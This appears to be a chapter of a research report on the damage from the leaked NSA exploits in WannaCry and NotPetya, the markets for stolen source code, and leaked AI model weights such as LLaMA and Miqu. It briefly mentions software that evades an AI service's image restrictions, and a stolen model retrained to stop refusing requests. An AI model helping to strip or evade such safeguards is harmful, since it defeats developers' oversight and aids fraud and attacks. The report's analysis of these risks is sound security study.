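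Investigators connected WannaCry to the group through similar code and infrastructure shared with earlier attacks, such as servers and internet addresses. In a later indictment, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks*, prosecutors charged two more men and alleged that all three belonged to North Korea's military intelligence agency. No court has tried them, so the evidence remains the prosecution's account.

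If WannaCry was meant to make money, it failed. The same complaint accuses the group of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, more than 600 times what it earned from WannaCry.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many of them used for their tax returns. The attackers had planted a backdoor, or hidden entry point, in the software. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that most companies operating in Ukraine were infected this way, including local subsidiaries of multinationals. NotPetya then spread from those subsidiaries through internal networks to offices around the world.

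Inside a network, NotPetya had two ways to reach the next computer. If that computer was unpatched, NotPetya could break in with EternalBlue or the related exploit EternalRomance. It also carried a version of Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory and had been circulating among hackers for years. If an administrator had recently logged in to the infected machine, NotPetya could use the administrator's password to log in to other machines, even patched ones. A single unpatched computer could endanger an otherwise up-to-date network.

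Crosignani and colleagues mistakenly describe EternalBlue as a password-harvesting tool as well.

NotPetya looked like Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, and it demanded bitcoin. But its makers had no way to track the codes that would unlock each victim's data, so they could not restore the files of anyone who paid. Victims sent them only about $10,000. NotPetya's purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices.

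The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers from Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Researchers call the unit Sandworm and believe it also attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2015. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the officers has stood trial.

### What NotPetya cost

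Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for firms that had reported losses. They left out Ukrainian and Russian companies, government agencies, hospitals and private firms. For the eight companies in their sample, the reported costs add up to $1.8 billion:

| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped for a time, and the company could not fill some vaccine orders |
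| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Its European subsidiary TNT Express was still handling some work by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | The company lost sales and spent $84 million on investigation and repairs |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
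| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Hospitals lost access to its dictation and transcription services |
| Beiersdorf (consumer goods) | $43 million | Offices had no email for days, and sales slipped into the next quarter |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Separate computer systems limited the damage |

The most widely quoted figure for the total, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, by then the president's former homeland security adviser, confirmed it to Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in Wired. The White House never published its calculation, so outsiders cannot check what it counted. Many later articles and company websites repeat the number without giving a source, which can make it look as if several people reached it independently.

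### The losses of the victims' customers

When Maersk's computers stopped, companies that relied on Maersk to ship their goods also lost money. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure these indirect losses. They used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each one with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no connection to the eight.

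They measured profit before interest and taxes as a percentage of a firm's assets, from 2014 to 2018, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at affected firms after the attack) − (change at comparison firms)

Suppose profits fell from 6.0 to 5.0 percent of assets at affected customers and rose from 6.0 to 6.3 percent at comparison firms. The estimated effect would be −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison firms' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a good year for the whole industry. The method works only if profits in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the attack. They had done so before 2017, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

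The estimated drop for customers was 1.3 points, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. This estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. This would make sense if the disruption caused the losses, because a firm that uses several shipping companies can switch to another. The researchers found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers.

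They calculated from the 1.3-point drop that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the direct damage. The peer-reviewed version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), also reports a fourfold amplification.

The $7.3 billion figure is much less certain than the finding that customers suffered. A drop equal to 1.3 percent of assets would total almost $120 billion a year, using the average assets the researchers list for each size group. That total is implausible, probably because the method gives small and huge firms equal weight, and huge firms are less likely to lose such a large share when one supplier fails. The $7.3 billion instead matches 1.3 percent of the customers' yearly profits. The multiplier depends so heavily on how the percentage is converted to dollars that it is only a rough guide, although the researchers call their figure conservative.

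Some of the customers' losses must also have been their competitors' gains. If a manufacturer could not ship its goods and a rival sold more, the manufacturer's loss counts in full, but society as a whole lost less. The $1.8 billion and the $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, close to the White House figure. The match only weakly supports that figure, because the study left out Ukraine and nobody knows whether the White House included indirect losses.

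### What the leak added to WannaCry

The Lazarus Group had a version of WannaCry before it had EternalBlue. Symantec reported in May 2017 that this earlier version was almost identical to the one used that month, except that it spread using stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue. On 10 February 2017, the earlier version infected more than 100 computers in one organisation within two minutes, and in March and April it reached at least five more organisations.

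The earlier version could spread very quickly inside a network but could not get from one organisation to the next by itself, so the attackers had to break into each victim separately. With EternalBlue, the May version infected hundreds of thousands of computers, most of them within a day.

The same people seem to have profited from Versions 1 and 2. According to the US complaint, quoted in PYMNTS's *North Korean Hackers Paid Using A Bitcoin Wallet*, ransoms from both passed through some of the same exchanges before somebody converted them to Monero. The comparison is imperfect, because the attackers may have wanted to keep the early attacks small while they tested the program. But even if they had wanted a worldwide outbreak in February, they would have needed a way into each network. Nearly all of WannaCry's damage is therefore probably due to their getting EternalBlue.

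The WannaCry attackers may not have used the Shadow Brokers' files directly. According to the FBI's chronology, as summarised in emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), the security company RiskSense published its own reconstruction of EternalBlue on 18 and 23 April. Between 23 April and 12 May, someone using an internet address already linked to Lazarus repeatedly visited the site where RiskSense had posted it. The FBI concluded that WannaCry used this version. Other accounts date RiskSense's code to 9 May, which would have left the attackers only three days to add it.

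RiskSense wrote its code to help professional testers find unpatched computers, but it also meant that the attackers didn't have to reverse-engineer the NSA's program themselves. After stolen material is released for free, honest researchers start improving and explaining it, and criminals can read their work too.

The comparison shows what EternalBlue added, but it cannot show that a sale would have been safer. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers were offering to sell an exploit for the same Windows service, and Lazarus had money from the Bangladesh theft. If Lazarus had bought EternalBlue then, it could have released a worm before any Windows computer had a patch. The claim that a free release does more harm than a sale depends on a careful buyer, like the Chinese spies who used their copies against selected targets.

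### What the leak added to NotPetya

The leak's share of NotPetya's damage is much harder to estimate. The attackers entered Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc and needed no NSA tool to do so. Even without the leaked exploits, NotPetya would have used stolen passwords to spread to many more computers inside each company, as early WannaCry had. The exploits helped it reach unpatched machines when it had not yet found a useful password. There is no reliable public estimate of how many computers it reached each way.

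Crosignani and colleagues write that the ease with which NotPetya moved between networks "depended on" the leaked code. That is reasonable if it means the exploits helped the attack spread faster and more widely. An attack could still have happened without them, because Sandworm had already caused serious damage in Ukraine before the leak, and M.E.Doc and Mimikatz would still have been available.

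Even if the exploits accounted for only a tenth of the White House's $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage, that would be $1 billion, probably more than the low estimates of WannaCry's cost. If they accounted for half, it would be $5 billion. These shares are only illustrative.

If the Shadow Brokers worked for Russia, the GRU might have had EternalBlue even if they had never published it. Publishing it would then have helped the GRU mainly by hiding its source, since using an exploit that anyone can download does not link the user to the theft.

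State hackers carried out both WannaCry and NotPetya, if the official attributions are right, although warnings about free releases usually focus on ordinary criminals. Criminals used the tools too. By September 2017, the makers of Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts, had added EternalBlue to it. But the worst damage came from groups that already had skill, money and infrastructure, and the release gave them one missing part.

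### Later uses of EternalBlue

Attackers kept using the exploit long after most people had installed the patch. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry infected about 10,000 machines at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and temporarily stopped production at several factories. At the end of that year, millions of computers were still vulnerable.

In October 2023, Kaspersky described StripedFly, a spying program that its researchers had at first mistaken for a simple cryptocurrency miner. It spreads with its own version of EternalBlue and had infected more than a million computers since 2017. An exploit can evidently stay useful for more than six years after a patch becomes widely available, although it works on fewer machines each year.

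The ransomware that locked thousands of the city of Baltimore's computers did not spread with EternalBlue, as Nicole Perlroth acknowledged in a 2021 book. Perlroth was one of the New York Times reporters who had written in May 2019 that the attackers used it.

### Damage compared with the Shadow Brokers' takings

The bitcoin at the Shadow Brokers' address was worth about $24,000 when somebody moved it. The highest estimate of their Monero income, plus the June and July payments from the one likely Zcash customer, brings the total to about $200,000. The lowest reasonable figure for the damage is the $1.8 billion that eight companies reported after NotPetya. WannaCry's total cost is very uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice put the damage from WannaCry and the same hackers' other attacks at "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars, while some estimates for WannaCry alone go up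 to $4 billion.

| Damage counted | Dollars of damage per dollar, if the group took $24,000 | If it took $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya's cost to eight companies: $1.8 billion | 75,000 | 9,000 |
| White House figure for NotPetya: $10 billion | 420,000 | 50,000 |
| The same plus the high figure for WannaCry: $14 billion | 580,000 | 70,000 |

These ratios count all of NotPetya's damage, although the leak caused only part of it. If the leaked exploits caused only a tenth of the eight companies' losses, and the group took $200,000, the ratio would still be 900 to 1. On the other hand, the table leaves out every later attack that used the same tools.

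The ratio compares what the attackers gained with what everyone else lost, so it doesn't measure what the tools were worth to a buyer. A thief who cuts a railway's signal cable may get $200 for the copper and cause delays that cost passengers $1 million, but no scrap dealer would pay $1 million for the cable. Likewise, nobody gained the $670 million that Merck lost. The people behind WannaCry made about $130,000 from their attack, so if they had wanted EternalBlue only for the ransoms, paying more than that for it would have made no sense.

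Caudill's estimate of $2 million or more for the April exploits is a better guide to their market price. Even at that price, the eight companies lost up to 900 times what a thief would have received for selling the exploits.

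## What happened to other stolen code and AI models

Other thieves have tried to sell stolen source code since 2016, and it has repeatedly proved hard to sell in public. Developers have also lost control of the weights of several AI models. The weights that leaked online seem to have got there without anyone trying to sell them first.

### Electronic Arts and CD Projekt

In June 2021 hackers advertised about 780 gigabytes of data from Electronic Arts (EA), an American video game publisher, for $28 million. The data included the source code of the football game FIFA 21 and of Frostbite, the software EA uses to build many of its games.

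The hackers told Motherboard that they had paid $10 for a stolen cookie, a file that keeps a user logged in to a website, and used it to enter EA's internal chat. There they posed as an employee who had lost a phone and persuaded technical support to give them a login code.

Nobody is known to have bought the code. The criminals who use such forums mostly want personal and payment data, and a rival games company that used EA's code would have risked a ruinous lawsuit. The hackers then tried to extort EA, which did not pay. In mid-July they published a 1.3-gigabyte sample, and later that month they released the whole collection for free, in an archive of about 751 gigabytes.

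EA's stolen code therefore went from failed sale to free release in under two months, following the same course as the Shadow Brokers' tools, but it did not lead to comparable damage. EA said that the hackers had not taken players' data and that it expected no effect on its business. The harm from a free release depends on what strangers can do with the files, and EA's code might help people write cheating software, but it doesn't break into other people's computers.

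The Polish games company CD Projekt announced in February 2021 that hackers had copied its data and encrypted some of its machines. The attackers claimed to have the source code of Cyberpunk 2077 and The Witcher 3, and the company refused to negotiate. Within days, somebody opened an auction for the stolen data on a Russian-language crime forum, with a starting price of $1 million, bid increments of $500,000 and a buy-now price of $7 million.

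This was a more serious auction than the Shadow Brokers'. According to KELA, an Israeli company that monitors such forums, the seller required bidders to have a deposit with the forum and was willing to use escrow. Losing bidders would have kept their money.

The seller soon closed the auction and said that a satisfactory offer had come from outside the forum, on condition that the code not be distributed further. Nobody has confirmed the sale. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, suspected that there had been no bids and that the seller had invented a buyer to save face. About four months later, in June, CD Projekt acknowledged that data from the breach was circulating online, so any buyer had lost the exclusivity he paid for.

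### Mistral's source code

In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP tried to sell source code from Mistral, a French AI developer that publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. The theft began when the group planted a worm in TanStack, a collection of free software that many developers use to build websites. The worm stole login details from developers who installed the infected version, then used those details to infect software that these developers published.

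Mistral was one of the victims. Mistral (2026) reports that infected versions of its developer packages appeared on two public download sites on 11 and 12 May. Some could not run the malicious code because a file was missing, but one worked and searched customers' computers for more login details. Mistral removed all the infected versions within hours and traced the problem to one developer's device.

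The stolen login details also gave the hackers access to private repositories, which are folders of code and their change history. TeamPCP told the site French Breaches, in an interview quoted by Clubic, that it had to rush to copy the repositories before Mistral noticed and cancelled the keys.

The group then offered almost 450 repositories, about five gigabytes, for sale on a crime forum. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked for a negotiable $25,000 and promised to sell to only one buyer. It threatened to publish the files on the forums for free if nobody bought them within a week. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the group also offered to delete its copy if Mistral paid. The offer combined a sale, extortion and the threat of a free release, which the Shadow Brokers and the EA hackers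 had mostly tried one after another.

The seller offered source code, and nothing in the sale description or the published file names refers to model weights. The archives Clubic lists include internal code for running and fine-tuning models (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), a security evaluation for chatbots, and tools for finance and law. One archive is named after a Pfizer request for proposals, so it may have contained commercial documents. Five gigabytes could hold a very small model, but a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

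Mistral and the thieves disagree about how valuable the files were. TeamPCP said the files covered training, testing and delivering models, including future projects. Mistral admitted a temporary intrusion into a code management system but said the hackers had reached only non-critical repositories and had not touched its hosted services, user data or research environments. A sample that the hackers sent Mistral contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing, which fits Mistral's account. But the sample covered only one of about 450 repositories, and Mistral has good reason to play down the theft.

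The one-week deadline passed around 19 or 20 May. It remains unclear whether anybody paid or whether TeamPCP carried out its threat. On 17 September, a new post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a crime forum, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Mistral denied any new intrusion. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer looked much like the set from May and shared file names with it.

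The September offer fits at least four explanations:

- TeamPCP never found a buyer, and one of its members was trying again.
- Somebody bought the files in May and was now reselling them.
- TeamPCP had sold the files but kept a copy, despite its promise of a single buyer.
- Somebody had obtained the files for free and hoped that a customer would not know this.

A buyer in September could not easily have told these four cases apart, and in three of them other people might already have had the code. So the second listing is weak evidence that the first sale failed, though it suggests that exclusivity is hard to preserve.

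The $25,000 price is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes to about $56 per repository, for a company that has raised billions of euros, but the group was in a hurry and had a lot of other stolen data to deal with, so it may have wanted a quick sale. The files may also have been as unimportant as Mistral said.

### What TeamPCP earned

TeamPCP's other thefts suggest that it was much better at stealing than at making money. Australian police estimate that the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 sets of login details and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They estimate that the cleanup cost hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026).

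Austin Larsen, a researcher at Google who followed the group, thought it had made only a few tens of thousands of dollars, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The group's self-described spokesman told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had earned about $20,000 in total. He also claimed to have stopped in March, before the Mistral theft, so his figure would not include any money from that sale.

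Police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026 and charged them with a total of 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of the charges is dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. That suggests the group, or at least one of the accused, may have earned more than Larsen thought. The charges are unproven. Even if TeamPCP made $100,000 and the clean-up cost only $200 million, its victims would have lost $2,000 for every dollar it gained.

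TeamPCP had tried to solve its problem by giving specialist criminals, including the extortion group ShinyHunters, access to its stolen data in return for a percentage of any ransoms. ShinyHunters then extorted victims on its own account and kept the money, and TeamPCP could not realistically sue for its share.

Dealing with other criminals was also risky for TeamPCP. An analyst from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had befriended a future member before the group became well known. Хакер's *Специалист Google внедрился в хак-группу TeamPCP* (2026) reports that the analyst joined the group's private chat in March 2026, along with about a dozen core members, and later got access to the server where the group kept stolen passwords. Google then asked Amazon, Microsoft and others to cancel the login details before anyone could use them. ShinyHunters gave Larsen a complete log of the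 chat, without knowing that Google already had someone inside.

A buyer who contacted TeamPCP that spring might therefore have been dealing with people whom Google was watching.

TeamPCP did not always treat publication as a last resort. In May 2026 the source code of a version of its worm appeared online, and the group soon offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. The security company Dataminr, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, saw the contest as a way to find recruits and buy the access they obtained. The group stood to gain more from giving the tool away than from selling it, because other people's break-ins would bring in more stolen passwords.

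Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP's motives seemed to mix money, disruption, attention and ideology. The Shadow Brokers' motives could be described in much the same way. Eriksen did not consider TeamPCP especially sophisticated. Even the worm was a copy of one that unknown hackers had used in 2025. He thought the group was dangerous because it quickly put other people's published exploits and ideas to use. This supports the claim that a free release is harmful, because groups like TeamPCP benefit from it.

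### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Three well-known leaks involved actual model weights. In none of them is anyone known to have asked for money.

**NovelAI, October 2022.** NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style images. Days after it launched its image generator, somebody broke into its code repositories. The company announced the breach on 6 October and said the leak contained proprietary software and source code. Anyone could soon download the image model's weights through a file-sharing network.

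NovelAI's model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, so hobbyists could run it with small changes to software they already had. They checked their setup by comparing its pictures with those from the paid service. They also merged it with other models. The simplest kind of merge averages the corresponding weights of two models, so weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. Merging takes very little computation and makes a model's origin harder to recognise. Many popular animation-style models released in the following months are widely believed to contain NovelAI's weights.

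**LLaMA, March 2023.** In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Another person then suggested on Meta's code page that the company add the link to its instructions, supposedly to save bandwidth.

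Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It relied on quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Other people fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. Some of this work did not depend on the leak, because it came from researchers who had legitimate access to the weights.

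Meta sent takedown notices, but too many people already had copies. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive that criminals could use the model for fraud, spam and malicious software. A month later Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially, which left little reason to want a leaked copy of the original.

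In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove it, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

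The leaked files were quantised, which had reduced their precision. Users converted them back to the usual format, which made the model easier to fine-tune and merge but did not restore the lost precision. Mensch also said that the copy carried a hidden watermark. If a developer gives each customer a different watermark, it may be able to tell who leaked a copy. An insider therefore risks being identified whether they sell the weights or give them away.

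These leaks show that people will quickly adapt and improve leaked weights, as RiskSense did with EternalBlue. Nobody seems to have tried to sell the weights, so the leaks aren't evidence that weights are hard to sell. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu probably wanted others to use the models, and thousands of researchers could already get LLaMA from Meta for free.

Nobody has publicly traced damage on the scale of WannaCry to any of the three leaks. That is mildly reassuring about free releases, but two of the leaked models were language models much weaker than the best commercial ones at the time, and the third generated images. A stolen copy of a leading model from 2026 could be far more dangerous.

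### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

The International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the risks of general-purpose AI, stated that no confirmed theft of model weights had been made public as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the leaks above.

The explanation for LLaMA and Miqu probably lies in how "theft" is defined. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders, and somebody with legitimate access passed them on, violating an agreement but without hacking in.

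NovelAI is a stronger counterexample because the company confirmed a break-in and its model was online within days. The statement may still be defensible if it was meant to cover only general-purpose models, not a specialised image generator. It is also debatable whether NovelAI confirmed the theft of the weights, since its announcement referred to software and source code. A more careful claim would be that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading general-purpose model's weights.

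The known incidents of 2026 do not contradict that version. At Mistral, the hackers took code. Around the same time, the infected TanStack software reached the devices of two OpenAI employees who had access to a limited number of internal code repositories. CNews reports that the hackers took some login details from those repositories and that OpenAI replaced the security certificates involved.

In March, a packaging error caused Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak also exposed internal plans, but it involved no theft and did not include the Claude models' weights.

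### Stolen accounts and computing time

Criminals steadily trade access to AI models. They steal a customer's password or API key (a string of characters that identifies the customer to the developer's computers) and use the service at that customer's expense. Google reported in 2026 that sellers were offering such access at discounts of up to 97 percent.

A seller can run this business from his own server, where he keeps many stolen keys and never gives one to a customer. The customer sends a question to the server, which forwards it to the AI developer with one of the keys and returns the answer. If the key's owner notices the bill and cancels the key, the server switches to another. The security company Sysdig calculated in 2024 that abuse of a single stolen cloud account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day.

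The difficulties that kept buyers away from the Shadow Brokers mostly do not arise here. A customer can find out within seconds whether the access works, start with a few dollars and stop paying when it fails. It doesn't matter that the seller has other customers. The seller can afford a huge discount because somebody else pays for the computing. The access doesn't last long, so he constantly needs new keys, which groups such as TeamPCP can supply. The security company CloudSEK found that one TeamPCP attack, on a program that connects users to more than 100 language models, had collected cloud keys and other secrets from over 2,500 organisations.

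When thieves steal only access to a model, the developer still controls it, though some sellers try to get around the developer's restrictions. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to resell access to its AI services and of supplying software to evade its restrictions on images.

Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own models on the answers. A company that can get much of the benefit of Claude's weights this way has less reason to pay a thief for them, even though it doesn't get a copy of the weights themselves.

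People can reach a model through an account even when it is not on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release widely. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had also been using it, partly through access that one of them had via a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems. The reports describe people using the model on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, where Anthropic could still end their access. They don't mention anyone copying the weights.

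### Why successful sales are missing from the record

| Case | What got out | Price asked | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD Projekt, February 2021 | Game source code | $1 million to $7 million | The seller claimed a private sale; data circulated online by June |
| Electronic Arts, June 2021 | Game source code | $28 million | No known buyer; failed extortion, then free release |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Image model weights and code | None known | Free release; users merged the model into others |
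| LLaMA, March 2023 | Language model weights | None known | Free release; users adapted the models to run on laptops |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Language model weights, quantised | None known | Free release; the developer left it online |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of a programming assistant | None | Accidental publication |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Source code | $25,000, negotiable | Sale or release unconfirmed; similar files on offer again in September |

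Nobody has confirmed a sale in any of these cases, but that is partly because of how they became known. A thief who publishes files wants people to find them, and one who advertises on a forum attracts journalists and security companies. If a thief sells quietly to one careful buyer, neither has any reason to mention it, and the owner may not know that anything was stolen.

Suppose thieves steal valuable code 100 times, selling it privately in 50 cases and publishing it in the other 50. If every release becomes known but only one private sale in ten does, the public record will contain 50 releases and 5 sales. Thieves will appear to publish 91 percent of what they steal, although the true figure is 50 percent.

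Although these numbers are invented, the bias they illustrate is real. Peter Williams sold exploits for three years before his arrest, and outsiders know what he was paid only because prosecutors charged him. This bias may be even stronger for weights than for exploits. Defenders can discover an exploit when someone attacks a computer with it, as happened with Jian at Lockheed Martin. A buyer of weights can run them on his own machines, where the developer can't see them being used.

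Thieves who advertise also likely have the fewest alternatives. Someone who already knows a broker or a foreign intelligence officer does not need a forum, and a government that steals weights for its own use will not sell or publish them. The failed sales in the table therefore show what happens to sellers who have to look for customers in public, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often stolen code or weights find a buyer.

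There is also some bias in the other direction, because sellers invent buyers, as the CD Projekt seller may have done, and exaggerate what they have. But people can at least see and question an invented sale, whereas a real sale that both sides keep secret can't be counted.

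## How model weights differ from exploits as goods for sale

Nobody has publicly reported a sale of a leading AI model's weights, so any estimate of their price has to be based on how weights compare with other goods, such as exploits. In some ways weights are easier to sell than exploits. A seller can show what the model does without handing over the file, and no patch can disable the model after the sale. But weights cost more to run, and they probably lose their value sooner, because the developers of open-weight models keep catching up.

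### Proving that the goods are genuine

An exploit is hard to demonstrate without giving it away. Weights are easier to sell because the seller can load the model onto his own servers and let the buyer send it questions without handing over the weights. The buyer can bring his own tests, such as unpublished programming problems, and check whether the model beats the best free models.

Good answers do not prove that the seller has the weights, however, if the developer also sells access to the model. A swindler could open an ordinary account, forward the buyer's questions and pass off the answers as coming from his own copy. People who trade in stolen accounts already run servers that relay questions in this way. This fraud is much harder with an unreleased model, because the swindler would first need access that the developer does not sell.

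A seller could also cheat by substituting a weaker model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) mentions statistical tests that catch this by comparing a service's answers with those of the model it advertises, but warns that a service could fake the result. A simpler test compares the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that two services count in the same question. If their counts always match, the services probably process text the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that this test worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models held back for a final check, it gave a usable measurement only half the time, and then recognised only half of the pairs from the same family.

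The buyer could instead ask for something an ordinary account does not offer, such as a version of the model retrained to stop refusing requests. That is better evidence but not conclusive, because clever prompts can sometimes get around refusals too.

The seller also has to limit the demonstration, because a buyer who asks the model enough questions can train his own model on the answers and might then no longer want to buy the weights.

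### Running cost

A hacker can launch an exploit from a laptop, but a buyer of model weights needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold them. If a model takes up two terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the buyer needs ten chips just to hold the weights, and more memory for the calculations. Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the ten chips to three, but make the weights less precise.

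The buyer also needs software that divides the work among the chips. The weights don't include the developer's own version, so the buyer would need skilled engineers who could adapt public software to the stolen model and keep quiet about it.

After that, every question costs money. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing for a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives newer prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. A simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Someone running a stolen copy of Claude would not pay Anthropic's profit margin, but a small operation would use its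 chips less efficiently than Anthropic.

Chips may also be hard to get. In an informal analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that world demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold.

The cost of running a model makes its weights harder to sell, especially to criminals and small states. It matters much less to a large company or government that already has the chips and staff.

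### How long exploits last

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a research group they call BUSBY, using data from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit stays publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after someone first finds the flaw. About a quarter last less than 1.5 years, and another quarter last more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection.

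An exploit's risk of becoming known did not clearly rise or fall with its age. Ablon and Bogart therefore used a constant yearly rate of 0.145, which gives

chance of surviving t years = e^(−0.145 × t)

An exploit has about a 65 percent chance of staying secret for three years. A constant rate of discovery also means that an exploit that has stayed secret for three years has the same expected remaining life as a new one. The age of the Shadow Brokers' tools was therefore a weaker reason to doubt that they still worked than it seemed, though the rate no longer applied once the NSA knew of the theft and could warn software makers.

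Someone who buys a stolen exploit should expect it to last much less than 6.9 years. The exploits in the data that came from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average he had seen was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that the data set was small and possibly unusual. The data also measured when flaws became public, so they could not show how often another spy agency had secretly found the same flaw.

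Exploits are fairly cheap to replace. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost of a typical one at roughly $30,000, not counting failed attempts, and reported that most sales to governments brought between $50,000 and $100,000. Exploits for difficult targets such as iPhones cost far more. AI may now be reducing the cost of some exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to create working exploits for about $1,000 each.

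### How long a lead in AI lasts

No buyer could train a leading model for $30,000, but one who waits may be able to download an equally good model. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap on the index was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at around three months.

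The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

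These results don't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at hacking.

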